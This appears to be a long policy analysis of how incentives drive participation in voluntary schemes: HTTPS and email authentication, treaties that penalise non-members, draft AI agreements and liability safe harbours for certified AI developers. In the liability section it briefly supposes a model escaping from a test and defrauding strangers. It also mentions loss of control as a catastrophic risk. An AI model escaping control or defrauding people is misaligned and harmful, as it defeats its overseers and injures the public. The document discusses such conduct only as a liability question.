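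Google could hardly have introduced a stronger warning in 2015. Someone who opens 100 pages runs into 60 insecure ones if 40% of page loads use HTTPS, but only two if 98% do. Thompson and colleagues say that high adoption made the stronger warning possible. They also point out that adoption had largely stopped growing since 2020, so the remaining insecure sites would probably have stayed insecure if Google had done nothing.

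### Compulsory logging of certificates

Browser makers also had to deal with certificate authorities that made mistakes or were hacked. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Because browsers accept a certificate for any website from any trusted authority, one careless authority can endanger sites that have never dealt with it.

*Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017) describes Certificate Transparency as one response to such break-ins. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. Logging was voluntary for most certificates at first, but Chrome made it a condition for trusting any certificate issued after April 30, 2018. Logging makes a false certificate much harder to keep secret, though it can still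 cause harm before anyone notices it.

Logging guards against cheating by participants but does nothing about websites that have no certificate. But browser makers can enforce their rules on certificate authorities effectively. After Symantec repeatedly issued certificates improperly, Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting its old ones during 2018. Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 popular, long-established sites and found that the number with certificates from Symantec or its GeoTrust and Thawte brands fell from 17,215 in January 2018 to 561 a year later. Many of the sites that switched had moved to DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business.

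### Which change mattered most

Let's Encrypt, the hosting companies and the browser makers all acted within a few years, so it is hard to divide the credit. Josh Aas, who ran Let's Encrypt, told Threatpost that the project couldn't take all the credit for the growth, but he thought it was no coincidence that adoption had taken off in the month it launched. The same sample of 141,000 sites allows a rough check.

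| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt | Average monthly fall in sites without HTTPS since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 | – |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 | 600 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 | 1,700 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 | 800 |

Free certificates were available throughout 2016, but the number of sites without HTTPS fell almost three times as fast in 2017, when the first "Not secure" labels were in place. During that faster period, the number fell by about 18,400, while Let's Encrypt gained about 10,100 sites. Even if all of those sites were new to HTTPS, Let's Encrypt would account for only 55% of the fall. Its share was probably smaller, because Aas and colleagues found that 75% of the long-established popular sites using Let's Encrypt already had certificates from another authority before they switched.

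This doesn't prove that the labels caused the rest. Hosting companies were adding free certificates at the same time, and the number of sites without HTTPS had already fallen by nearly 5,900 in the second half of 2015, before Let's Encrypt had much effect. Popular sites could more easily afford certificates, so the sample probably understates how much free ones helped small sites.

*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) compared popular sites with smaller ones. In August 2017, HTTPS worked on 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites but only 45% of the next 990,000. Let's Encrypt, which provides free certificates, had issued 17% of certificates among the less popular sites and 4% among the top sites, which suggests that price mattered more to the owners of small sites.

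A site's hosting company seems to have mattered even more. Cloudflare switched on HTTPS automatically and for free, and 80.6% of the less popular sites there had it. The figure was 23.8% at GoDaddy, which charged extra for HTTPS on several of its plans, and 25.4% among sites that ran their own servers. Having server software that worked with Let's Encrypt's installation tool made almost no difference. These are only correlations, and owners who care about security may choose Cloudflare for that reason. Still, an automatic setting also covers owners who might never get round to running even an easy tool.

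Telling owners about a problem has less effect. In controlled experiments, more website owners fixed faults in their HTTPS set-up when researchers messaged them directly, but the increase was small.

Free certificates and warnings most likely made each other more effective. Let's Encrypt gave the same explanation for its growth in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### How Gmail changed the behaviour of senders

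Two changes at Gmail are somewhat easier to interpret, because fewer other things happened at the same time. Email providers can use TLS to encrypt messages sent between them, which protects the messages from eavesdroppers on the network but not from the providers. In February 2016, Gmail began to show an open red padlock on messages from providers that didn't use TLS. Google reported that the amount of encrypted mail arriving at Gmail rose by 25% in the next 44 days. There was no comparison group, and other providers may already have been planning to upgrade, but such a large rise in six weeks is unlikely to be a coincidence.

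Only Gmail's users saw the padlock, but it changed how other email providers behaved. A provider whose customers write to Gmail addresses doesn't want those recipients to see a broken lock, and one engineer there can fix the problem for all its customers.

Gmail's later rules concern the identity of the sender. They rely on three technical standards, which together make it difficult to forge the domain in an email's "From" line:

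- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send email for a domain.
- DKIM is a signature that the sending server adds to each message with the domain's private key.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner publish instructions for messages that fail.

In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication from everyone who sent mail to it. Google said the following year that unauthenticated messages reaching its users had fallen by 75%. In February 2024 it introduced stricter rules for anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, including a requirement to use all three standards. In April it started rejecting some mail that broke the rules. Yahoo brought in similar requirements. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024.

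Google is measuring the success of its own policy here, and blocking unauthenticated mail reduces how much of it users receive even if no sender improves. But Google also said that 50% more bulk senders were following its recommended practices, so some do seem to have changed.

Like PGP, DKIM signs emails, but it spread widely because a domain's mail server can sign for everyone who uses the domain, without any of them having to learn about keys. Its attestation is weaker, since a DKIM signature shows which domain takes responsibility for a message but not which person wrote it. Let's Encrypt also accepted a weaker attestation. Some certificate authorities check an applicant's business registration, but Let's Encrypt checks only control of the domain, because software can do that without human help.

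### Why low costs and warnings work together

A website owner who cares only about money will adopt HTTPS if it costs less than the visitors a warning would drive away. In symbols, the owner joins if

*C* < *V* × *s* × *w*,

where *C* is the yearly cost of joining, *V* is the income the site earns from its visitors, *s* is the share of visitors whose browser shows a warning, and *w* is the share of those who leave when they see it.

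Suppose a small site earns $1,000 a year, 60% of its visitors use a browser that shows warnings, and 10% of those visitors leave. Staying insecure costs the owner 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 = $60 a year.

| Yearly cost of HTTPS | No warning (loss of $0) | Mild warning (loss of $60) | Strong warning, 40% leave (loss of $240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $178 for a certificate | Stays insecure | Stays insecure | Adopts HTTPS |
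| $20 of the owner's time | Stays insecure | Adopts HTTPS | Adopts HTTPS |

A strong warning would have worked even with paid certificates, but when most websites were insecure, it would have annoyed users so much that they might have switched browsers. Free certificates let browser makers start with a mild warning, which helped raise the share of secure websites until a strong warning was bearable. With PGP, the expected loss from leaving off a signature has always been close to zero, because no big email provider warns about unsigned messages.

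Market concentration matters too. Chrome has roughly two-thirds of the browser market, so Google could change *s* for almost every website with one update. If a relying party with 2% of the audience showed the same warning, our owner would lose only $2 a year.

### Who could play the browser's part for AI

An AI relying party would need a large audience that developers want to reach and a quick way to check attestations. Four kinds of organisation nearly meet these requirements.

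| Relying party | What it could do when an attestation is missing | Who would be out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Warn users or refuse the app | Websites, and developers who sell to businesses |
| Cloud marketplaces that sell access to models | Warn buyers or refuse to list the model | Developers who sell directly or keep their models private |
| Social media platforms | Label or limit unmarked images and videos | Harmful uses that never involve posting anything |
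| Large buyers, including governments | Refuse to buy | Developers who don't need those customers |

App stores are in the position most like that of browsers. Apple and Google run the main stores for phones, and Apple has already enforced China's registration rules by removing apps without a permit. But a store reviews an app, while the model behind it usually runs on someone else's servers. A developer could pass the review with one model and switch to another the next day, unless the store kept checking.

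Cloud marketplaces are closer to the HTTPS model. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell businesses access to models from many developers. Either could ask developers for a registry entry or a reviewed safety case, and make customers click through a warning if there was none. But both companies also build their own models, and competitors would suspect that the rules favoured them. Google had much less of a conflict of interest over HTTPS, because rival websites could all get free certificates, so it had little to gain from making them look insecure.

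Social media platforms are at an earlier stage. They would first have to label marked content more reliably. Warning users about all unmarked content now would be as disruptive as a strong warning about insecure sites would have been in 2015.

Large buyers can demand attestations without annoying millions of users, and some governments have begun to put AI conditions in their procurement rules. Large buyers are also the most likely to read a complicated document, which may be why companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more.

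Hosting companies such as Hugging Face could fill in most of a registry entry automatically when someone uploads a model, and image-generation services could turn on watermarking unless a customer turned it off. This would bring in small developers who have never thought about attestation, as Cloudflare and others did with website owners. Thompson and colleagues found that some of the companies responsible for the most insecure traffic had never paid attention to the problem.

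### Where the comparison breaks down

TLS shows a visitor which website is at the other end of the connection, but not whether that website is honest. By some counts, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2018. Many had certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues argue that certificate authorities can't police content because they don't see enough of it and it changes too quickly. Visitors sometimes took the padlock as a seal of approval, which is one reason browser makers shifted to warning about sites without HTTPS.

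An AI equivalent that copied the web closely would show who made a model but little about whether it is dangerous. Software can verify identity in seconds by confirming control of a domain, and the answer is yes or no. It could also check a signature on an image or the presence of a registry entry. Experts take much longer to review a safety case, and they may still disagree. If an AI regime made joining as cheap and automatic as Let's Encrypt did, it could reach very high coverage with an attestation that contains no information about safety. If it kept the expert review, joining would stay expensive, and relying parties would need much stronger penalties to get the same coverage.

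The reasons for staying out also differ. A phishing site needs visitors, so even criminals had an incentive to get a certificate. An AI developer that keeps its model for its own use has nothing to lose from a warning. With downloadable models, a warning may even attract people looking for a model without safeguards, who might see the lack of a safety case as a reason to choose one.

Google could also move slowly on the web because an insecure recipe site did limited damage. Almost ten years passed between Chrome's first "Not secure" labels and the permission prompt of 2026. Frontier AI models have changed greatly in less time than that, so a regime that waits for 95% coverage before it penalises anyone may wait too long.

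The biggest difference between insecure websites and dangerous AI models is who gets hurt. The people most at risk from an insecure website are usually its visitors, so a browser can protect them by warning them away. Most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm don't use it, so they would never see a warning. App stores and marketplaces could still reduce the money and attention a non-participant receives. That may be enough to make an ordinary company join, but it can't protect the public from a developer willing to do without both.

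## Treaties that penalise staying out

Google could put a warning on an insecure website without asking its owner. No organisation has that kind of power over governments, so countries that want others to join a treaty must apply the pressure themselves, often by restricting trade with those that stay out. The results have been mixed. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years.

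### When joining pays

Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty that limits a dangerous activity. Each country that joins gives every country, inside or outside the treaty, a benefit *b*. To join, a country gives up *c*, which is more than *b*. Each member also imposes a loss *p* on every non-member, for example by refusing to sell it something.

If *k* countries have already joined, the next one gets (*k* + 1)*b* − *c* by joining and *kb* − *kp* by staying out. Joining is better if

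*k* > (*c* − *b*) ÷ *p*.

With *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *p* = 1, joining pays once more than three others have joined.

| Other countries in the treaty | Result of joining | Result of staying out, with no penalty | Result of staying out, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a country always gets 3 more by staying out, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although all ten would get 6 if they all joined. The penalty makes full membership stable, but it doesn't get the treaty started. In a group of three, each member gets −1 and would get 0 by leaving, so the group dissolves. In a group of five, no member gains by leaving and every outsider gains by joining.

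Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has studied this problem since the 1990s. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he started from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. He concluded that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can improve little on what would happen without them.

The example shows why, assuming that members drop the treaty once they gain nothing from it. Without penalties, a group of five can last. Each member gets 1, and if one left, the other four would gain nothing by continuing and would stop, so the leaver would lose the 1 it had been getting. But a sixth member could leave safely, because the remaining five would continue, and it would get 5 instead of 2. The group therefore stays at five whether there are ten countries in the world or a hundred, even though a hundred countries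 would get 96 each if they all joined.

*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation, provided the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which delays its taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. For example, if the minimum were five, the first four countries could ratify without risk, since the treaty would not bind them until a fifth did. If the threat works, every country joins and members never have to restrict trade, so the threat of sanctions may explain a treaty's membership even if sanctions have never been used.

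Even then, the treaty may fail. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe linking trade to a shared benefit as, at best, a coordination game. Each country's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so they may all join or all stay out.

Outsiders must also believe that members will carry out the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Suppose each member gains 1 if an outsider joins. If cutting the outsider off costs each member 2 in lost trade, the outsider can reasonably expect them to give in. If it costs them 0.1, the outsider should take the threat seriously. Each member would also prefer to leave enforcement to the others,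 since all members benefit whoever does it. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (2006) analyses this problem for environmental treaties.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. CFCs were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and industry. The limits on making and using these chemicals were strict and tightened over time, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

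The Protocol had both features that Barrett later analysed. It could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. It took effect on January 1, 1989. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990. Bans on exporting the chemicals to non-members, and on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, followed in 1993. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, called this use of trade restrictions novel and counted 163 ratifications by 1997. Membership became universal in 2009. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI laboratory, cites the Protocol as a precedent and notes its reputation as the first UN treaty that every country ratified.

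The threat of a trade ban was easy to believe. Members made most of the world's CFCs and bought most of the products that contained them, so a country that stayed out could lose both its supplier and its customers. Members gave up little, because they did most of this trade with each other. The ban even helped their manufacturers, since competitors could no longer move to a non-member country, keep using cheap CFCs and export refrigerators back to members.

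The Protocol also succeeded for reasons other than trade restrictions. Chemical companies were close to having substitutes, and American officials expected the United States to gain from a phase-out even if it acted alone. In the model, *b* was larger than *c* for the United States, so it needed no penalty to make it join. China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. If such a fund cuts *c* from 4 to 2 in the example, joining is worthwhile once more than one other country has joined, instead of more than three.

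The summary of a later pamphlet, Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), credits the Protocol's credible sanctions along with its other compliance rules. That seems fair. The trade bans probably mattered most to middle-sized industrial countries, which could otherwise have attracted the factories that members were closing.

The Protocol also exempted non-members from the trade bans if they showed that they met the same limits as members, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than on whether it had signed.

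### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on April 29, 1997, six months after the 65th ratification. Members may not make or keep chemical weapons. The treaty also sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, and limits what members may sell to non-members:

- Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and their closest ingredients, and members may never transfer these to a non-member.
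- Schedule 2 contains other ingredients with some commercial uses, and members have had to stop trading these with non-members since April 2000.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, and members may still sell these to a non-member if its government certifies that they are for peaceful purposes.

The rules are therefore strictest where the least money is at stake, so the penalty costs members little but doesn't hurt non-members much either.

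There is some evidence that the prospect of exclusion influenced the United States. American chemical companies lobbied hard for ratification and warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. But the government had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining required little military sacrifice.

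The Convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Egypt says it won't join while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Losing access to a few industrial chemicals matters little beside a dispute about nuclear weapons, so it isn't surprising that the trade rules haven't persuaded Egypt to join.

Syria joined in 2013, but only after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons after it joined. Syria's membership was still of some use, because inspectors could enter the country and oversee the destruction of the weapons it had declared.

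### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it. It recognises five nuclear powers, and all other members promise to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they can get help with civilian nuclear power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the treaty's membership at 191, a total that still includes North Korea. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have never joined.

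At first the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hardly penalised staying out. Members could sell a reactor to a non-member as long as inspectors had access to that reactor and its fuel. The buyer could still run a weapons programme at other facilities, which inspectors had no right to visit. A member without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, so in this respect non-members got better terms.

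India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1992 the Group began to require buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for 22 years, and its three main holdouts all had nuclear weapons or could make them quickly.

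The rule did hurt India, which had little uranium of its own. By 2008 its reactors were running at not much more than half capacity for lack of fuel. But the treaty recognises a country as a nuclear power only if it tested a weapon before 1967, so India could have joined only by giving up its arsenal. The fuel shortage was nowhere near enough to make it do that.

On September 6, 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India an exception to its export rules. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and to continue its voluntary halt on nuclear testing, but it kept its weapons and left the other eight reactors uninspected. The United States had pushed for the exception because excluding India stood in the way of a closer partnership. The exclusion also kept American, French and Russian companies from reactor sales they hoped to make there.

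Supporters of the deal could reasonably argue that it put more Indian reactors under inspection than decades of exclusion had. But Pakistan soon asked for the same treatment, and other governments could see that a large enough country might get most of the benefits of membership without joining.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. If the withdrawal was valid, North Korea left the treaty before it tested a weapon. If not, it is a member that broke the treaty. Years of UN sanctions have not persuaded it to give up its weapons.

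### What made exclusion work

| Treaty | Ratifications needed to begin | Members | What non-members lose | What a country can keep by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1989) | 11, with two-thirds of world consumption | All countries | Supplies of the chemicals, and customers for goods containing them | A cheap chemical that would soon have substitutes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 65 | 193 | Trade in a limited range of chemicals | Chemical weapons |
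| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | 43 | 191 | Nuclear fuel and equipment, under strict rules only since 1992 | Nuclear weapons |

Exclusion worked best when members controlled something non-members needed and could withhold it without much harm to themselves. Both conditions held for CFCs. With chemical weapons, the penalty did members little harm but covered too little of what the holdouts needed. Nuclear suppliers controlled fuel that India badly wanted, but they had more to lose by refusing it as India's economy and diplomatic importance grew.

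Whether a trade penalty works also depends on how much a government values staying out. A government may give up a cheap refrigerant to protect its exports, but it is unlikely to give up a weapon it believes it needs to survive. Trade penalties are therefore less likely to bring governments into an AI treaty if they come to see advanced AI as that kind of weapon. They are more likely to work if governments mainly want AI for economic growth, because exclusion from trade would cut into that growth.

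For AI, the obvious thing to withhold is advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries also reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

### Whether an AI agreement needs penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) reports a result that seems to count against penalising outsiders. In its model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. Safety precautions have a cost at every step. A developer that skips them avoids that cost and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains. Developers tend to copy whatever strategy is earning the most.

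With these numbers, unsafe development is better even for the two developers collectively if the chance of disaster is below about 33%, because the extra speed is worth the risk. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any rules. Between those figures, both would be better off if both developed safely, but each has an incentive not to.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to act safely. If a developer promises and then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to promise is not punished. This voluntary system did better overall than one that punishes everyone who acts unsafely. Developers that stayed out flourished when risk was low, where their speed was useful, and safe behaviour became much more common when risk was in the middle range. However, some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient.

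The voluntary system implicitly penalises staying out. Developers willing to commit act safely only towards others that also commit, and otherwise they cut corners too. A non-joiner therefore loses the advantage of racing against a slower, careful opponent. Han and colleagues cite this as one reason honest non-joiners lose out in the middle range. In the real world this penalty could be very dangerous, because careful developers would have to cut corners whenever they faced a non-joiner.

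The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also did other people damage worth ten times the prize, the level of risk below which unsafe development is better for everyone would fall from 33% to about 3%. So the case for leaving non-joiners alone is reasonable for ordinary commercial products but weak for systems that could cause a catastrophe. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review of this work, acknowledges that these models also simplify by treating developers as either completely safe or completely unsafe.

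Other models are about governments. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) or pause. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and find four possible situations:

- Both states pause, because they think a catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
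- Both race, which is most likely when they are almost level and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they trusted the other to do the same, but either outcome is stable.
- The leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing, because it sees a chance to overtake.

A trade penalty would be most useful in the last of these situations, where one state has a reason to stay out whatever the other does. In the third, reassurance might be enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the world is in something like the third situation, so rational states would be unlikely to need much enforcement. The argument depends on every capable state believing that superintelligence would be disastrous for it too. A government that doubts this could stay out and race, and Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on perceived rather than actual danger.

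A state that is ahead may be reluctant to join because it has more to give up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that joining could still make sense for a state with an 80% chance of winning the race, given plausible views about the value of victory and the risk of disaster. If joining doesn't make sense for the leading state, the state behind could offer concessions, which in the joining model lower *c* for the state that is hardest to attract.

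*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that states may also stay out because they expect others to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this fear could grow during a pause. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop advancing, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly restarts, it can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years in, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.

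More monitoring can make up for this until it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the two countries. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works. These figures depend on invented national payoffs, so they can't be used to estimate how long a real pause would last. Gan's model also has only two countries, so it leaves out the danger of a third that stays outside and keeps advancing openly.

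### How draft AI agreements treat non-members

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the full text of a possible treaty, which the United States and China would lead. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 used, and would keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

Several articles deal with countries that don't join:

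- Members normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment for making such chips, and sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation and tracking.
- Members are free to gather intelligence on dangerous AI work in non-member countries and to share it, but they have no duty to do so.
- Members may act against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. They would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but could go as far as sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

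By contrast, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, provided inspectors can monitor how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues describe this access as an incentive to join. They are more cautious about equipment for making chips, because a country might join, build its own factories and then withdraw. Even selling this equipment to another member would need approval from the council that runs the treaty, which would at first consist of the United States and China.

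The draft would let non-members rent monitored remote access to chips in member countries. Exclusion would then do less harm to ordinary businesses, and the owner of the chips could cut off a customer that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a possible later step.

The military clause goes much further than the trade rules in the three older treaties. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. This might prevent a conflict between members without stopping a non-member, which would have made no such promise, from retaliating.

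Most other proposals pay less attention to countries that don't join. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and finds export controls on AI chips in three. Only the proposal by Scher and colleagues also covers other advanced chips and non-members' use of rented chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a milder incentive, where members make access to their markets conditional on following the rules. It compares this to the EU's AI Act, which bars systems that break its rules from the European market.

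Finke considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO, with some less capable countries left outside. One of these outsiders might obtain enough chips to match the leaders. Because the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice. A single non-member could then cause the whole treaty to collapse. If it came close to catching up, some members might leave, which would weaken the penalty on outsiders and give other members a reason to leave too. In the example with ten countries, a treaty with six members could survive the loss of one member, but not of three.

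### The case against exclusion

Exclusion can encourage a country to become self-sufficient. After its 1974 test, India lost much of its foreign nuclear assistance and built up its own reactor industry. An AI developer without foreign chips has a similar reason to find or make others, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has its own growing supply chain. In the model, self-sufficiency lowers *p*. If each member can impose a loss of only 0.3 on a country, that country does better by joining only when more than ten others have joined. There are only nine others, so it would do better to stay out even if all of them joined.

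A penalty may therefore work for only a few years, which favours using it early. The nuclear suppliers waited until 1992 to use theirs. A government that mainly wants to slow a rival down might still prefer exclusion to trade, but a slower rival with its own suppliers may be harder to bring into a treaty later.

Exclusion may also seem illegitimate, as Barrett warned about trade restrictions in general. A small country with no frontier AI could lose access to advanced chips because it refused a treaty that two great powers wrote and control. It might have good reasons to refuse, such as the cost of inspections or a fear of espionage. If many countries saw exclusion as illegitimate, some members would probably start quietly selling them chips.

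Exceptions reduce this resentment, but they can reward countries for holding out. Suppose a country in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that members will eventually exempt it. The penalty it expects falls from 1 to 0.5, so joining becomes worthwhile only when there are more than six members, rather than more than three. After 2008, a large country had good reason to expect an exemption from the nuclear rules.

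The Montreal Protocol had a better solution. It set the terms for exempting non-members in advance and applied the same limits to them as to members, so a country couldn't get a better deal by waiting. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but has an uncertain diplomatic status. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it lets inspectors into its nuclear facilities. An AI treaty could offer the same arrangement to any country willing to accept inspections but unable or unwilling to sign.

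## Legal benefits for joiners and duties for everyone

A government has more power over companies than treaty members have over other governments, because it can change the laws companies must follow. It can reward developers that join a voluntary scheme, usually with protection from lawsuits. It can also place a duty on every developer and count joining the scheme as one way to meet it. American proposals began with rewards, while the EU relies on a general duty.

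### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Tort law lets people sue someone whose wrongful act has harmed them. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, the hospital might sue the chatbot's developer for taking too little care. Nobody knows how American courts would decide such cases. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes removing this uncertainty for developers that accept outside checks:

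1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses a certifier, which audits it once a year against published safety and security standards.
3. While its certificate lasts, the developer has a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
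4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the certifier's rules, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which ends the protection of every developer that the certifier approved.

The safe harbour covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, its developer would still be liable. The safe harbour therefore wouldn't have helped OpenAI or Anthropic with the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

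Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. The law doesn't let victims of phone fraud sue the phone company, because people can misuse such services in countless ways. Without a similar rule for AI, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first safety standards. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AI developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, while a phone company can't easily make its network refuse a fraudulent call. Ball answers that certifiers would require such safeguards and could update the requirements faster than courts could.

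### Which developers would want a safe harbour

A developer that cares only about money will seek certification if

*C* < *q* × min(*L*, *A*),

where *C* is the yearly cost of certification, *q* is the yearly chance of losing a major misuse case, *L* is the damages in that case, and *A* is the value of the assets a court could seize. The formula uses the smaller of *L* and *A* because a developer can't lose more than it has. The table assumes that *C* is $2 million, *q* is 2% and *L* is $5 billion.

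| Developer | Assets a court could seize | Expected yearly loss without protection | Seeks certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $50 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | $200 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Small start-up | $10 million | $200,000 | No |
| Anonymous developer | $0 | $0 | No |

The safe harbour is worth most to rich developers. Ball notes that plaintiffs tend to sue the richest defendant, even if another company is more to blame. For example, the Chinese agent Manus used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue if Manus had caused harm.

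The reward also depends on the law outside the scheme. If courts decided that developers are never responsible for misuse, *q* would fall to zero and developers would have no reason to seek protection. A legislature could make certification more attractive by making uncertified developers easier to sue.

Ball also considers two weaker forms of protection. One could cover only incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Under the other, courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims of a catastrophe would then have a better chance of compensation, but Ball expects that some companies would no longer join.

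Developers that release model weights might value protection especially highly. Ball points out that they could always have kept tighter control by not releasing the weights, so a court might blame them no matter how careful they were. But they can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies, so they might struggle to meet a certifier's standards. Ball suggests that a separate certifier, with its own standards, could serve them.

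### Bills on independent verification

Lawmakers usually call the private certifiers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* and Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describe the main American measures. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes the model, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.

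| Measure | Status | Must developers take part? | Effect of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Failed in the 2026 session | No | A shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law since spring 2026, with up to five IVOs | No | Helps a company in court, without a complete shield |
| Virginia's study | Under way since an April 2026 law | Not decided | Not decided |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Yes, for the largest frontier developers | IVOs audit risk management and report to federal overseers |

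The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Under that draft, an IVO that found a serious threat would tell the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop it.

The federal bill keeps Ball's private certifiers but makes certification compulsory for the developers that matter most. Fathom, the model's main promoter, also concedes that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, though it thinks participation should be voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. A safe harbour may be enough when the few developers who decline to take part would cause only a few extra accidents, but not when one of them could cause a disaster.

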